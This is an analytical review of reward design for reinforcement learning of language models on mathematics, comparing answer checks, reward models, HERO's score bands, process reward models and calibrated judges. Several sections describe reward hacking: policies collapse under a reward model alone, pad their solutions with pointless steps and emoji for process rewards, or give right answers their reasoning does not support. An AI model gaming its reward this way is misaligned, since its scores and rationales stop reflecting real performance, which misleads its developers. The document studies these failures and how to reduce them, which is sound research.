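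AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model specialized for mathematics, accepts a response if its score reaches the threshold. The rules accept almost no wrong answers but miss many right ones. The strictest rule rejects a correct answer over details such as punctuation. At low thresholds, the reward model accepts more right answers but also up to nearly half of the wrong ones. At threshold 7, it accepts fewer right answers and more wrong ones than the best rule.

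A reward model is trained only to compare responses to the same prompt, so a single threshold for all problems is a harsh test of it. Tao and colleagues also measured how well the model ranks responses within a prompt, using the responses from one training step. For the median prompt, a randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time. The mean across prompts was 79%, and for 13.7% of prompts the ranking was close to chance.

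This measure doesn't quite fit how HERO uses the reward model. The answer check has already sorted answers into right and wrong, so the reward model only has to rank answers within each group. Its ability to recognize right answers matters mainly when the check rejects one by mistake, because the reward model can then raise that answer to the top of the lower band.

### Results on two base models

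The team trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base. They first fine-tuned each model on 2,000 correct solutions it had written, then trained it using GRPO with rewards from the reward model alone, the rule-based check alone or HERO. Each training set had 2,000 problems, which were all easy to check, all hard to check or half of each.

In the table, the first number is the average accuracy in percent on four tests with easily checked answers. The second is the average on HardVerify-Math and TextBookReasoning, two tests with hard-to-check answers. For those two, an OpenAI model compared each answer with the reference.

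| Policy and training problems | Before RL | Reward model | Answer check | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, easy to check | 48.2 / 47.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen, hard to check | 48.2 / 47.1 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen, mixed | 48.2 / 47.1 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker, easy to check | 33.3 / 27.0 | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
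| OctoThinker, hard to check | 33.3 / 27.0 | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
| OctoThinker, mixed | 33.3 / 27.0 | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO has the highest average in every row, 1.7 to 9.2 points above the better of the two single rewards. It also comes first in 34 of the 36 comparisons on individual tests.

The paper's text misreports one of these results. It gives 47.4 as the answer check's accuracy on hard-to-check tests and concludes that the check did worse there than the reward model. In the table, 47.4 is the check's accuracy on the *easy* tests after training on hard-to-check problems. On the hard tests it reached 54.2, slightly above the reward model's 53.7 and well above the starting 47.1. Training with a strict check on hard-to-check problems therefore slightly lowered accuracy on easy tests but raised it on hard ones.

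"Hard to check" is also a loose label for the training problems. To find them, the team had a model attempt each problem and kept those where the attempt failed the check. An attempt can fail because the check doesn't recognize a correct answer or because the answer is wrong, so the set probably includes many problems that were too difficult for the model. The conference version, *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2026), attributes HERO's smaller gains on this set to the many prompts for which the check rejected every response. That explanation fits the results for Qwen but not for OctoThinker, which did best with HERO when it trained on these problems.

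Several details call for caution about the exact size of the gains:

- **Test size.** On HardVerify-Math, which has 250 problems, Qwen's score after easy-to-check training was 73.2% with HERO and 61.0% with the answer check. That is almost three standard errors even if the two results were independent, so the choice of test questions alone is an unlikely explanation. The smaller leads are less secure.
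- **Training runs.** The team averaged the easy tests over eight random seeds, but these seem to vary only the sampled answers. The paper reports no repeated training runs.
- **A probable copying error.** The Qwen runs that used the reward model on hard-to-check and on mixed problems have identical scores on all four easy tests.
- **Noisy readings.** In the published training curves for Qwen, the HERO run starts at 72.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and the answer-check run at 69.2%, although both should be the same model at that point.

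More encouragingly, the same curves show that HERO's responses passed the rule-based check about 75% to 78% of the time late in training, compared with about 63% for the policy trained on that check alone. Better credit for right answers that the rule rejects can't fully explain HERO's advantage, because HERO also did better on the rule-based check itself.

### What happens without the answer check

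Tao and colleagues also trained with the reward model alone on four sets of problems. When they trained on hard-to-check problems, the average score rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to roughly zero by step 150. With mixed problems, accuracy reached about 80% before collapsing in the same way. With the two easy-to-check sets, it settled between 75% and 80%.

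Unlike Feng and colleagues' Model RL, these runs are a clear case of reward hacking even under the strict definitions. The reward model was the same throughout, so the different results came from the training problems. Tao and colleagues point out that the reward model was trained on problems with checkable answers, which suggests that it is less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Difficulty may also have contributed, since training has mostly wrong answers to reinforce when the policy rarely finds a right one.

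The collapse is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the run trained with the reward model on hard-to-check problems scores 79.6% on MATH500, presumably from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. If so, the table makes the reward model look better than it is, because a developer could pick that checkpoint only by measuring accuracy during training.

### Which parts of HERO matter

The team varied one part of HERO at a time, using Qwen and the easy-to-check problems. The last column appears to show only HardVerify-Math scores, since HERO's 73.2 matches its score on that test.

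| Variant | Easy tests | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| HERO, α = β = 0.05 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| band for wrong answers only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| band for right answers only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| no bands | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| no difficulty weight | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| α = β = 0.1 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| α = β = 0.2 | 59.4 | 68.6 |
| 72-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | 71.4 |

Ranking the wrong answers helped about twice as much as ranking the right ones. Correction RL uses the reward model only to rank right answers, which was less useful in this test. Part of the benefit of ranking wrong answers may come from right answers that the check rejected, since the reward model can still score them above other rejected answers.

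Wider bands did worse on one training set, but on mixed problems the middle width was best. A width of 0.1 scored 58.8 and 71.4, compared with 56.4 and 68.8 at 0.05 and 58.1 and 69.6 at 0.2. HERO's main results use the width that scored best for each training set on the same tests those results report. The single rewards had no such setting to tune, so some of HERO's lead may be due to this choice.

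A reward model with ten times as many parameters brought no clear benefit. The 1.8-point loss on the hard test amounts to four or five problems. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models withstand more optimization, but HERO's narrow bands limit how much the reward model can help or hurt.

HERO did much better than simply adding the two signals together. Tao and colleagues tried a weighted sum of the answer check and the reward model:

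| Weight on the answer check | Easy tests | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |

The best of these sums did about as well as the answer check alone, which scored 58.3 and 61.0. The paper does not specify whether the team rescaled the reward-model scores before adding them. If it used the raw scores, then with a weight of 0.5, a wrong answer outranks a right one whenever its reward-model score is more than one point higher. In the example, C would get 1.0 and B 0.3. With a weight of 0.9, the lead must exceed nine points, which is possible for a reward model whose average score rose from below 5 to above 40 in training.

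Tao and colleagues also used two language models as answer checks in place of the rule. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the better results on hard tests. After easy-to-check training with it, the Qwen policy scored 58.1 on the easy tests and 62.5 on the hard ones. That hard-test score is more than halfway from the rule's 57.1 to HERO's 66.3, without any reward model. After mixed training, the policy scored 58.0 and 63.3, within a point of HERO on both. An answer check that misses fewer right answers may therefore provide much of HERO's advantage on hard-to-check answers.

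### When every sampled answer is wrong

If a group contains no right answer, every response falls in the lower band, and their order depends only on the reward model's scores. Tao and colleagues see it as an advantage that HERO can learn from such groups, since a plain answer check provides no training signal for them. But the policy may be learning from a mistakenly high score.

How much damage this does depends on whether GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven responses like D and one like C make up a group of eight. The table compares C's advantage under HERO with that of a lone right answer under a plain answer check:

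| Group of eight | Rewards | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer, plain check | one 1, seven 0 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| C and seven like D, HERO | one 0.05, seven −0.05 | 0.0875 | 2.65 |

Without the division, the narrow band keeps C's advantage at a tenth of the right answer's. Dividing would make the policy learn the wrong answer C exactly as strongly as it learns a lone right answer, whatever the band's width. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that with only two responses, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

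Yang and colleagues' formula has the same weakness, and they did divide by the standard deviation. The problems they chose made such groups rare, at least early in training.

HERO's groups of eight for Qwen are more likely to contain no accepted answer. If the policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, about 10% of groups contain no right answer. The check also misses some right answers, so it accepts nothing in a larger share of groups. That share is 22% if it recognizes each right answer with a probability of 68.4%, and 44% if the probability is 38.6%. Some of these groups do contain right answers, and the reward model may still score one of them highly. In the others, its scores can only determine which wrong answer is reinforced.

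HERO's published experiments don't separate these two cases. A simple test would keep the bands but skip every group in which the check accepts no answer. If accuracy stayed the same, developers could drop the riskiest part of the method.

### Did HERO divide by the standard deviation?

Neither version of the paper gives the formula for the advantage. Both describe the algorithm as GRPO, which normally divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division would cancel out the difficulty weight w, because multiplying every reward in a group by w also multiplies the standard deviation by w.

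A reader raised this point on Hugging Face's page for *Hybrid Reinforcement*. An author replied that the team had removed the normalization during training and forgotten to mention it, and the conference version still doesn't mention it. Anyone who reproduces HERO from the paper could easily get this wrong, because verl, the training framework the team used, includes the normalization in its ordinary GRPO. verl's documentation page, *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, lists the setting that turns the normalization off, but the paper's tables of training settings omit that setting.

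Removing the difficulty weight lowered the scores by 1.2 and 3.8 points. This fits the author's reply, since removing the weight should have changed nothing if the division had been in place. The support is weak, because the 3.8-point drop is only about ten problems. It is also unclear from the reply whether the comparison runs omitted the division. If only HERO omitted it, some of its lead could come from that change and not from the bands.

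Other work suggests that the change matters more for learned scores than for a plain answer check. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division by the standard deviation improved both quality and diversity when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry reward model, because the division had magnified small, noisy differences. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and exact. That is because in a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all the rewards are equal, so dividing by it is almost like dividing by a constant.

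Fractional rewards have no such lower limit. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation model whose reward for an item is the share of people who chose it. With the division, an item chosen by one person in 40 can earn the same advantage as one chosen by all 40. In one run, the KL divergence jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained without trouble once the team controlled the length of its lists, so such a failure is possible but not typical.

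Ge, Yin and colleagues, however, argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt a suitable step size, and they prove that it speeds up learning under certain assumptions. Dr. GRPO, a common variant, leaves out the division, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the key difference between the three algorithms. The division makes steps larger where the rewards vary less, whereas HERO's difficulty weight makes them larger where the reward model's scores vary more.

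Even without the division, groups in which every answer is wrong still carry some risk. At the maximum weight of 3, C's advantage in the group above would rise from 0.0875 to 0.26. The Qwen runs also had no KL penalty and went through the training problems 20 times, so small errors could add up.

### Gate, floor and band

The designs so far use three kinds of protection against reward-model errors. Correction RL combines a *gate*, which gives every wrong answer the same low reward, with a *floor*, which raises the reward of every right answer to some minimum. A *band* confines the scores of right and wrong answers to separate ranges, as HERO does. The table gives the effect that each reward-model error still has on the policy's reward:

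| Reward-model error | Gate alone | Floor alone | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer scored too high, right answers in the group | none | full | limited: stays below every right answer |
| Wrong answer scored too high, no right answers in the group | none | full | can decide which response training reinforces |
| Right answer scored too low | full: may fall below wrong answers | none below the floor | limited: stays above every wrong answer |
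| Right answer with bad reasoning scored too high | full | full above the floor | limited by the top of the band |

"Limited" in the first row can still mean harmful. In the group of A, C and six responses like D, before the difficulty weight, HERO gives the wrong answer C an advantage of −0.04 at a setting of 0.05 and +0.05 at 0.1, the setting the team used for mixed and hard-to-check problems. A gate would always make C's advantage negative, because a right answer in the group raises the average above the reward for wrong ones.

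The last row shows the benefit of the band. The nonsense solution E, whose final answer is right, had a reward-model score of 2.5. In a group of all five responses, E's advantage is 3.0 times that of the clear solution A under Correction RL, 1.3 times under the Qwen2.5-Math formula, and 1.1 times under HERO. The latter two don't detect the bad reasoning, but they greatly reduce the extra reward for it. In a group where every answer is right, however, dividing by the standard deviation would magnify the difference again.

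All three protections rely on the answer check. If the check rejects a right answer, a gate gives that answer the lowest possible reward, while a band can still give it a higher reward than other rejected answers.

A developer could also combine a gate for wrong answers with a band for right ones. This would stop every false high score on a wrong answer, including those in all-wrong groups, and still limit the reward for a response like E. One variant of HERO has this form, with a band only for right answers. It scored 60.3 on the easy tests and 65.2 on the hard one, compared with 59.4 and 62.2 without bands and 62.0 and 73.2 for the full method. In that experiment, the safer design lost about two-thirds of the benefit of the bands.

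## Whether a reward model still helps once answers are checked

Every correction so far keeps the reward model and limits the damage it can do. A developer who has a reference answer for every problem could instead use the answer check as the whole reward. The results so far are mixed. Feng and colleagues' reward model did worse on its own than the answer check, but Tao and colleagues' HERO, which combines the two, did better than the check. Because a reward model adds expense and errors, it is worth using only if it supplies something that the check does not.

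### A second opinion on the final answer

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added two kinds of reward model to an answer check. (This is a different team from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who studied overoptimization.) An *outcome reward model* estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is right. A *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning.

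The team trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems. A right answer earned 5 points, and each reward-model score added between 0 and 1. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with greedy decoding and then with randomly sampled answers:

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| before RL | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| answer check alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
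| check + outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| check + process reward model | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| check + process reward model with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| check + process reward model with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| check + process reward model with both | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The outcome reward model made no difference. The team says this is because it only estimates whether an answer is right, which the check already establishes. HERO's reward model could contribute more because the check missed many right answers and HERO's bands magnify small differences in score. Without such bands, a good outcome reward model scores most right answers near 1, so it barely separates them.

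### Paying for padding

The process reward model was harmful. To label its training data, Gao, Xu and colleagues had a language model write eight continuations from each step of a solution, and they counted the step as correct if at least one reached the reference answer. An empty remark rarely stops every continuation from reaching the answer, so needless steps are usually labeled correct and the reward model gets little training to score them low.

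The policy's reward included the sum of the step scores, so adding steps raised the reward. The policy learned to write many short, pointless steps, and later single words and emoji. One published sample earned 146 points, which takes more than 140 steps. The 11.16% accuracy in the table was measured at the end of the first pass through the training problems, and it fell further after that.

The team proposed two repairs. Let s<sub>k</sub> be the score of step k in a solution with K steps. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

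$$\text{Clip:}\quad r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

*Delta* replaces each score with its difference from the next one and gives the last step nothing, because the answer check already rewards the ending:

$$\text{Delta:}\quad r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ s_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

Suppose a clean solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. A padded solution has the same three steps, with ten needless ones that score 0.7 each inserted before the last. With η at 0.8, the step rewards add up as follows:

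| Solution | Raw scores | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Padded | 9.6 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

With raw scores, a padded solution with a wrong answer gets 9.6, while a clean solution with a right answer gets 7.6. Under Clip, needless steps lower the total, or leave it unchanged if they score above the threshold. Under Delta, all the terms except the first score cancel, so the total is s<sub>1</sub> regardless of the solution's length. A right answer then gets between 5 and 6 points and a wrong one between 0 and 1, so every right answer outscores every wrong one, as with HERO's bands.

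The later scores still matter under Delta because PPO credits each step with the reward from that point onwards. The differences from step k onwards add up to s<sub>k</sub>, so each step before the last gets credit for its own score and the final answer, but not for the steps that follow. If Clip is applied first, scores above the threshold have no effect, and a score below it reduces only that step's credit.

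Both repairs stopped the collapse, but the gain over the answer check was small. With greedy decoding, the combination led by 0.86 points on MATH's 5,000 test problems, which is about one standard error if the two results were independent. The team repeated the comparison on five other models with up to 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, the combination's average lead on MATH was 0.4 points with greedy decoding and 1.2 points with sampled answers. With sampled answers it led on every model, so the reward model probably gives a modest benefit.

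### DeepSeek's decision

The Chinese company DeepSeek used no reward models when training its R1 reasoning models on mathematics, coding and logic problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two reasons. The company had observed that policies hack learned reward models, both outcome and process, during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model to counter this would also take a lot of computing power and complicate training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, adds that DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

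The first model in the series, R1-Zero, learned only from rules that checked its answers and format. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that large gains are possible without a reward model, though one well protected against reward hacking might have increased them further.

DeepSeek did use reward models for general requests, where it had no reference answers. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons and another for safety on 106,000 labelled prompts. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. During that stage, the language model's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The ArenaHard gain may be somewhat inflated,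 because DeepSeek labelled the helpfulness comparisons with ArenaHard's judging prompt.

### What step-by-step credit costs

Step scores can be computed from answer checks alone, without a reward model. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They cut each response at five points, had the policy write four continuations from each cut and checked the answers. If two of four continuations from one cut are correct and three of four from the next, the segment between them earns 0.25. Because there is no learned scorer to exploit, this is a fairly clean test of whether credit for individual steps is useful in itself.

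On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the step rewards led plain GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of the text generated, so plain GRPO could make 584 updates with the tokens that the step rewards used for 50. The step rewards finished 14.3 points behind when both methods used the same number of tokens, and 7.8 points behind when both trained for the same time. With a single continuation per cut, these gaps shrank to 6.8 and 2.2 points.

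A learned alternative that needed less compute performed about as well as plain GRPO. It used a simple regression, refitted at every update, to predict each segment's chance of success from the policy's internal state. Its better version scored 0.7 points above plain GRPO at equal tokens and 0.7 below it at equal training time.

These results cover models of up to 4 billion parameters on problems with numeric answers. The original version of VinePPO, one of the methods the team adapted, had beaten GRPO with more continuations and a different training recipe. A finished process reward model needs no continuations during training, so the 91% figure does not apply to it. Still, a comparison at equal numbers of updates favors any reward that takes extra computing power.

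### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

The best argument for a second scorer is that an answer check ignores the rationale, so even the nonsense solution E about Sam's dimes gets full marks. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives a starker example. The rationale derives −11, but the response ends with 10 and would receive the full reward.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such failures into six types. The most serious is the "miracle step", where a derivation that isn't working suddenly arrives at the right answer. The paper attributes these steps to the model recalling a memorized answer instead of deriving it, though it describes the link as a correlation. Easy or guessable problems could produce the same pattern.

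Training on the answer alone can make a model more likely to give reasoning that doesn't support its answer. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and text, and had a language model judge whether each rationale supported its final answer. With only an answer check as the reward, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of answers that were both right and supported by their rationale rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from right answers that contradicted or did not follow from their reasoning. Between steps 60 and 140, the share of all responses with such a mismatch rose from 6% to 19%.

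### Ranking only the responses that pass

To reward sound reasoning without risking high scores for wrong answers, Jia and colleagues introduced the Groupwise Ranking Reward. A language model reads all the responses to a question that passed the answer check and ranks them by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. Let n be the number of passing responses, b<sub>i</sub> the number ranked below response i and c<sub>i</sub> the number tied with it. The response's raw score is

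$$\tilde s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c_i}{n-1}$$

It is the share of the other passing responses that response i beats, with a tie counted as half a win. The method then subtracts the average raw score of the passing responses. That average is always ½, because each pair of responses shares exactly one point. The total reward is therefore

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \tilde s_i - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

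If only one response passes, it earns 1. Right answers earn between 0.5 and 1.5. In the previous section's terms, this combines a gate for wrong answers with a band for right ones.

Suppose the judge ranks the three right answers about Sam's dimes in the order A (clear), B (terse), E (nonsense). In a group with the wrong answers C and D, the results are:

| Response | Raw score | Reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage from the check alone |
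|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | +1.54 | +0.82 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.69 | +0.82 |
| E | 0 | 0.5 | −0.17 | +0.82 |
| C and D | none | 0 | −1.03 | −1.22 |

Training now makes the nonsense solution slightly less likely, even though its answer is right. But if E were the only right answer in its group, it would still get the full 1.

Jia and colleagues compared this reward with two others that also add a score for reasoning to the answer check. One uses a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. The other asks the same language-model judge to score each response separately. The percentages are averages over five benchmarks, with 500 questions from each:

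| Reward | Right answers | Right and supported |
|---|---|---|
| before RL | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| answer check alone | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| check + process reward model | 49.1 | 46.8 |
| check + separate scores | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| check + group ranking | 55.9 | 54.7 |

The 7.3-point lead over the plain check in the last column is far too large to result from the choice of test questions. However, a language model judges consistency, so part of the lead could come from similar biases in the training judge and the test judge. The 2.3-point lead in ordinary accuracy avoids that problem but is less certain, at about 1.6 standard errors if the results were independent.

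The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because only the ranking reward excludes wrong answers. Under the published formula, responses that fail the answer check still receive the separate scores or the process reward model's score, so a wrong answer with perfectly scored steps gets the same reward as a right answer whose steps all score zero. A fairer test would also limit those scores to responses that pass the check.

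Ranking also seems to give steadier rewards. When the team repeated the judging four times on the same responses, the variance of the reward was 38% lower with ranking than with separate scores. Part of that reduction may come from wrong answers, if the average included them, because their ranking reward is always zero. The judge receives only text, so it can detect a rationale that contradicts itself but not one that misreads the image.

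### A judge that never sees the answer

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, went further and replaced the answer check during training. Their reward comes from a language model with about 26 billion parameters and an added output layer. The model takes a problem and a response and assigns probabilities to "correct" and "incorrect". Because language models tend to favour one position, the method presents the options in both orders and averages the results.

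The probability p then passes through a correction known as Platt scaling:

$$r = \sigma\big(a \log\tfrac{p}{1-p} + b\big)$$

The aim is calibration, so that about 80% of responses with a reward of 0.8 are right. The team fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled responses from other language models and then kept them fixed, so reference answers affect the reward only through those labels. With a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71.

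They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with several rewards and the same settings otherwise. The algorithm was Dr. GRPO, which preserves the size of differences in reward. Accuracy on MATH500 came out as follows:

| Reward | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| before RL | 72.2% | |
| random | 72.8% | +0.65 |
| ordinary language-model judge | 75.5% | +3.35 |
| calibrated judge | 76.8% | +4.65 |
| answer check | 76.9% | +4.75 |

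The result with the random reward rules out the possibility that training would have helped with any reward. The calibrated judge did about as well as the answer check (95% interval for the difference: −1.75 to +1.50 points). Agnihotri and Kapoor also compared the judge's rewards with the true answers throughout training. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's actual accuracy and never drifted upwards, so there was no sign of reward hacking.

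The calibration's contribution is less clear. The ordinary judge was a model of the same size with the same corrections, and the calibrated judge's lead of 1.3 points over it was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement may come from a large model grading a much smaller one.

### Problems the policy mostly fails

In 57% of the groups in that experiment, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so a plain answer check gave no training signal. The Groupwise Ranking Reward can still rank the answers when all eight are right, but like the answer check, it gives no signal when all eight are wrong.

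Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore ran a second experiment on 1,758 problems that the starting model solved at most three times in eight attempts. Here the judge also estimated where the first error occurred, and a failed response earned partial credit for the share of its steps before that point. The estimates corresponded to real errors. The policy succeeded 13.3% of the time when it restarted failed solutions just before the flagged step, and 6.9% when it restarted them just after. For randomly chosen steps, the rates were 9.1% before and 9.7% after.

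Without the answer check, this reward raised MATH500 accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the check alone. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the judge's probabilities had become too high, averaging 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right. With partial credit included, right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the check's 1 and 0.

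A change in how often answers are right could explain much of this. In the labelled calibration data, 36% of responses were right. If that rate fell to 17% and nothing else changed, a response with a calibrated probability of 50% would have a 27% chance of being right. A higher rate could likewise explain why the judge was slightly underconfident in the first experiment, where the policy was probably right far more than 36% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but have not yet trained a policy that way.

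Adding the partial credit to the answer check gave the highest score. A right answer earned 1 and a failed one at most 0.5, and the policy reached 75.7%. That is only 0.4 points higher than with the check alone, a difference well within chance, and each training step took about twice as long. With equal training time, the lead might disappear.

Choosing better problems also avoids uninformative groups and takes less compute. Singh and colleagues predicted the policy's success rate on 24 candidate problems and trained mostly on those with predicted rates closest to 50%. With the same number of tokens, this improved one small model by 1.7 points and another by 0.8, but it didn't significantly improve four others with the same set of problems. Plain GRPO came within half a point of those gains when its initial learning rate was doubled.

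### When each result applies

The evidence against reward models is strongest for long training runs that aim only at correct final answers. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses during training, roughly 200 times the 25,600 that the policy generated in Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment. A judge that shows no sign of being hacked in the shorter run might still fail at R1-Zero's scale.

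The evidence that a reward model still helps comes mostly from scorers much larger than the policy. Jia and colleagues used a judge with about 20 billion parameters for a policy with 7 billion, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was about 15 times the size of its policy. The process reward models that did harm were the same size as the policies they scored. A developer training the most capable model available has no stronger judge to use. Both successful judges were also general language models, not reward models trained on a small set of comparisons, so their results are weak evidence for keeping a reward model like Feng and colleagues'.

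Training without reference answers also requires a judge that is well calibrated on the problems used. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained policies only on mathematics. When they tested the judge on programming tasks without new labels, only 74% of the answers it gave a raw probability above 0.9 were right. Calibrating on a hundred labelled programming examples roughly halved the raw probabilities' calibration error, so a developer without reference answers for training would still need some for calibration.

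## Comparing responses with a reference when exact matching is impossible

Many requests have no single right answer. Someone who asks how to comfort a friend who has lost a job could get dozens of good replies, so a program can't reliably recognize a good one by checking whether it exactly matches a stored reply. But a developer may have one good reply for each prompt, written by a person or a stronger model. The scorer can compare other responses with this reference answer, though the reference alone can't settle whether they are right.

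Developers use these references in three main ways. They score the response and the reference separately and reward the difference, show both to a scorer that compares them, or train a scorer to judge whether the two seem to come from the same source.

### Limiting the reward for a large lead

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, took the first approach. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses the reward

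$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where y<sub>ref</sub> is the reference response. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the reward model's own estimate of the probability that the response beats the reference. Suppose the reference scores 5:

| Score of the response | Lead over the reference | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.881 |
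| 9 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 13 | 8 | 0.9997 |

Raising the score from 5 to 9 adds 0.48 to the reward, but raising it from 9 to 13 adds less than 0.02. The policy therefore gains little from the very high scores that are most likely to be false.

PAR is designed to keep the reward within fixed limits and to make it rise quickly at first and then level off. Extreme rewards destabilize the critic, the model that predicts future reward in PPO. In several of the team's runs with other methods, quality began to fall once the reward-model score reached about 6.

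PAR's reference is a response from the reference policy, not a known good answer, so at the start of training the lead is close to zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Without this centring, typical scores could fall where the sigmoid is almost flat, as they can in the Qwen2.5-Math formula. Fu and colleagues found that a sigmoid without a reference did much worse. By default they averaged the reward over ten reference responses per prompt, but a single one worked about as well.

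The PAR experiments used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO and a reward model that ordered about 70% of test pairs correctly. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for response length, against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge.

| Method | Best checkpoint | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| raw reward-model score | 70.5 | 0.1 |
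| several reward models merged into one | 70.0 | 60.7 |
| score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 69.0 | 67.0 |
| logarithm of the sigmoid | 72.2 | 47.6 |
| PAR | 69.4 | 70.8 |

PAR's final result can exceed its "best" because the team chose the best checkpoints on a different test. PAR's advantage is that its policy stayed near its peak, so the developer did not need to stop training at the right moment. The policy was no better than the one the raw score produced at its peak. PAR kept its win rate in a second pass through the data, while merging and rescaling did not.

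Squashing the scores preserves their order, so a response with a falsely high score still ranks first. At the KL penalty of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, the closed-form optimal policy still increases by a factor of about 34 the odds of a response scoring 13 over one scoring 9. They accept that hacking is unavoidable if training continues for long enough.

### What the subtraction contributes

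Subtracting the reference's score shifts all the scores for a prompt equally, which leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. It also leaves the optimal policy under a KL penalty unchanged, whatever the algorithm, because it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor. Subtraction can still make PPO training more stable, since the critic no longer has to learn which prompts tend to receive high scores. Fu and colleagues describe an older method whose only correction is to subtract the average score of several reference responses. Under GRPO, this method would train the policy exactly as the raw scores do.

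Any benefit from a reference under GRPO must therefore come from squashing the difference or from a scorer that reads the reference. Here is what squashing does to a group of four responses when the reference scores 5:

| Score | Advantage from the raw score | Advantage after squashing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.17 | −1.45 |
| 5 | −0.65 | −0.41 |
| 9 | +0.39 | +0.91 |
| 13 | +1.43 | +0.95 |

If the 13 is a false high score and the 9 is accurate, squashing almost removes the false score's lead. This helps here only because the group also contains poor responses. If seven of eight responses score 9 and one scores 13, GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes the squashing, as it does HERO's narrow bands, and the 13 still gets an advantage of 2.65. The protection weakens as the whole group's scores rise above the reference. Without the division, squashing would cut the 13's advantage from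 3.5 to about 0.015.

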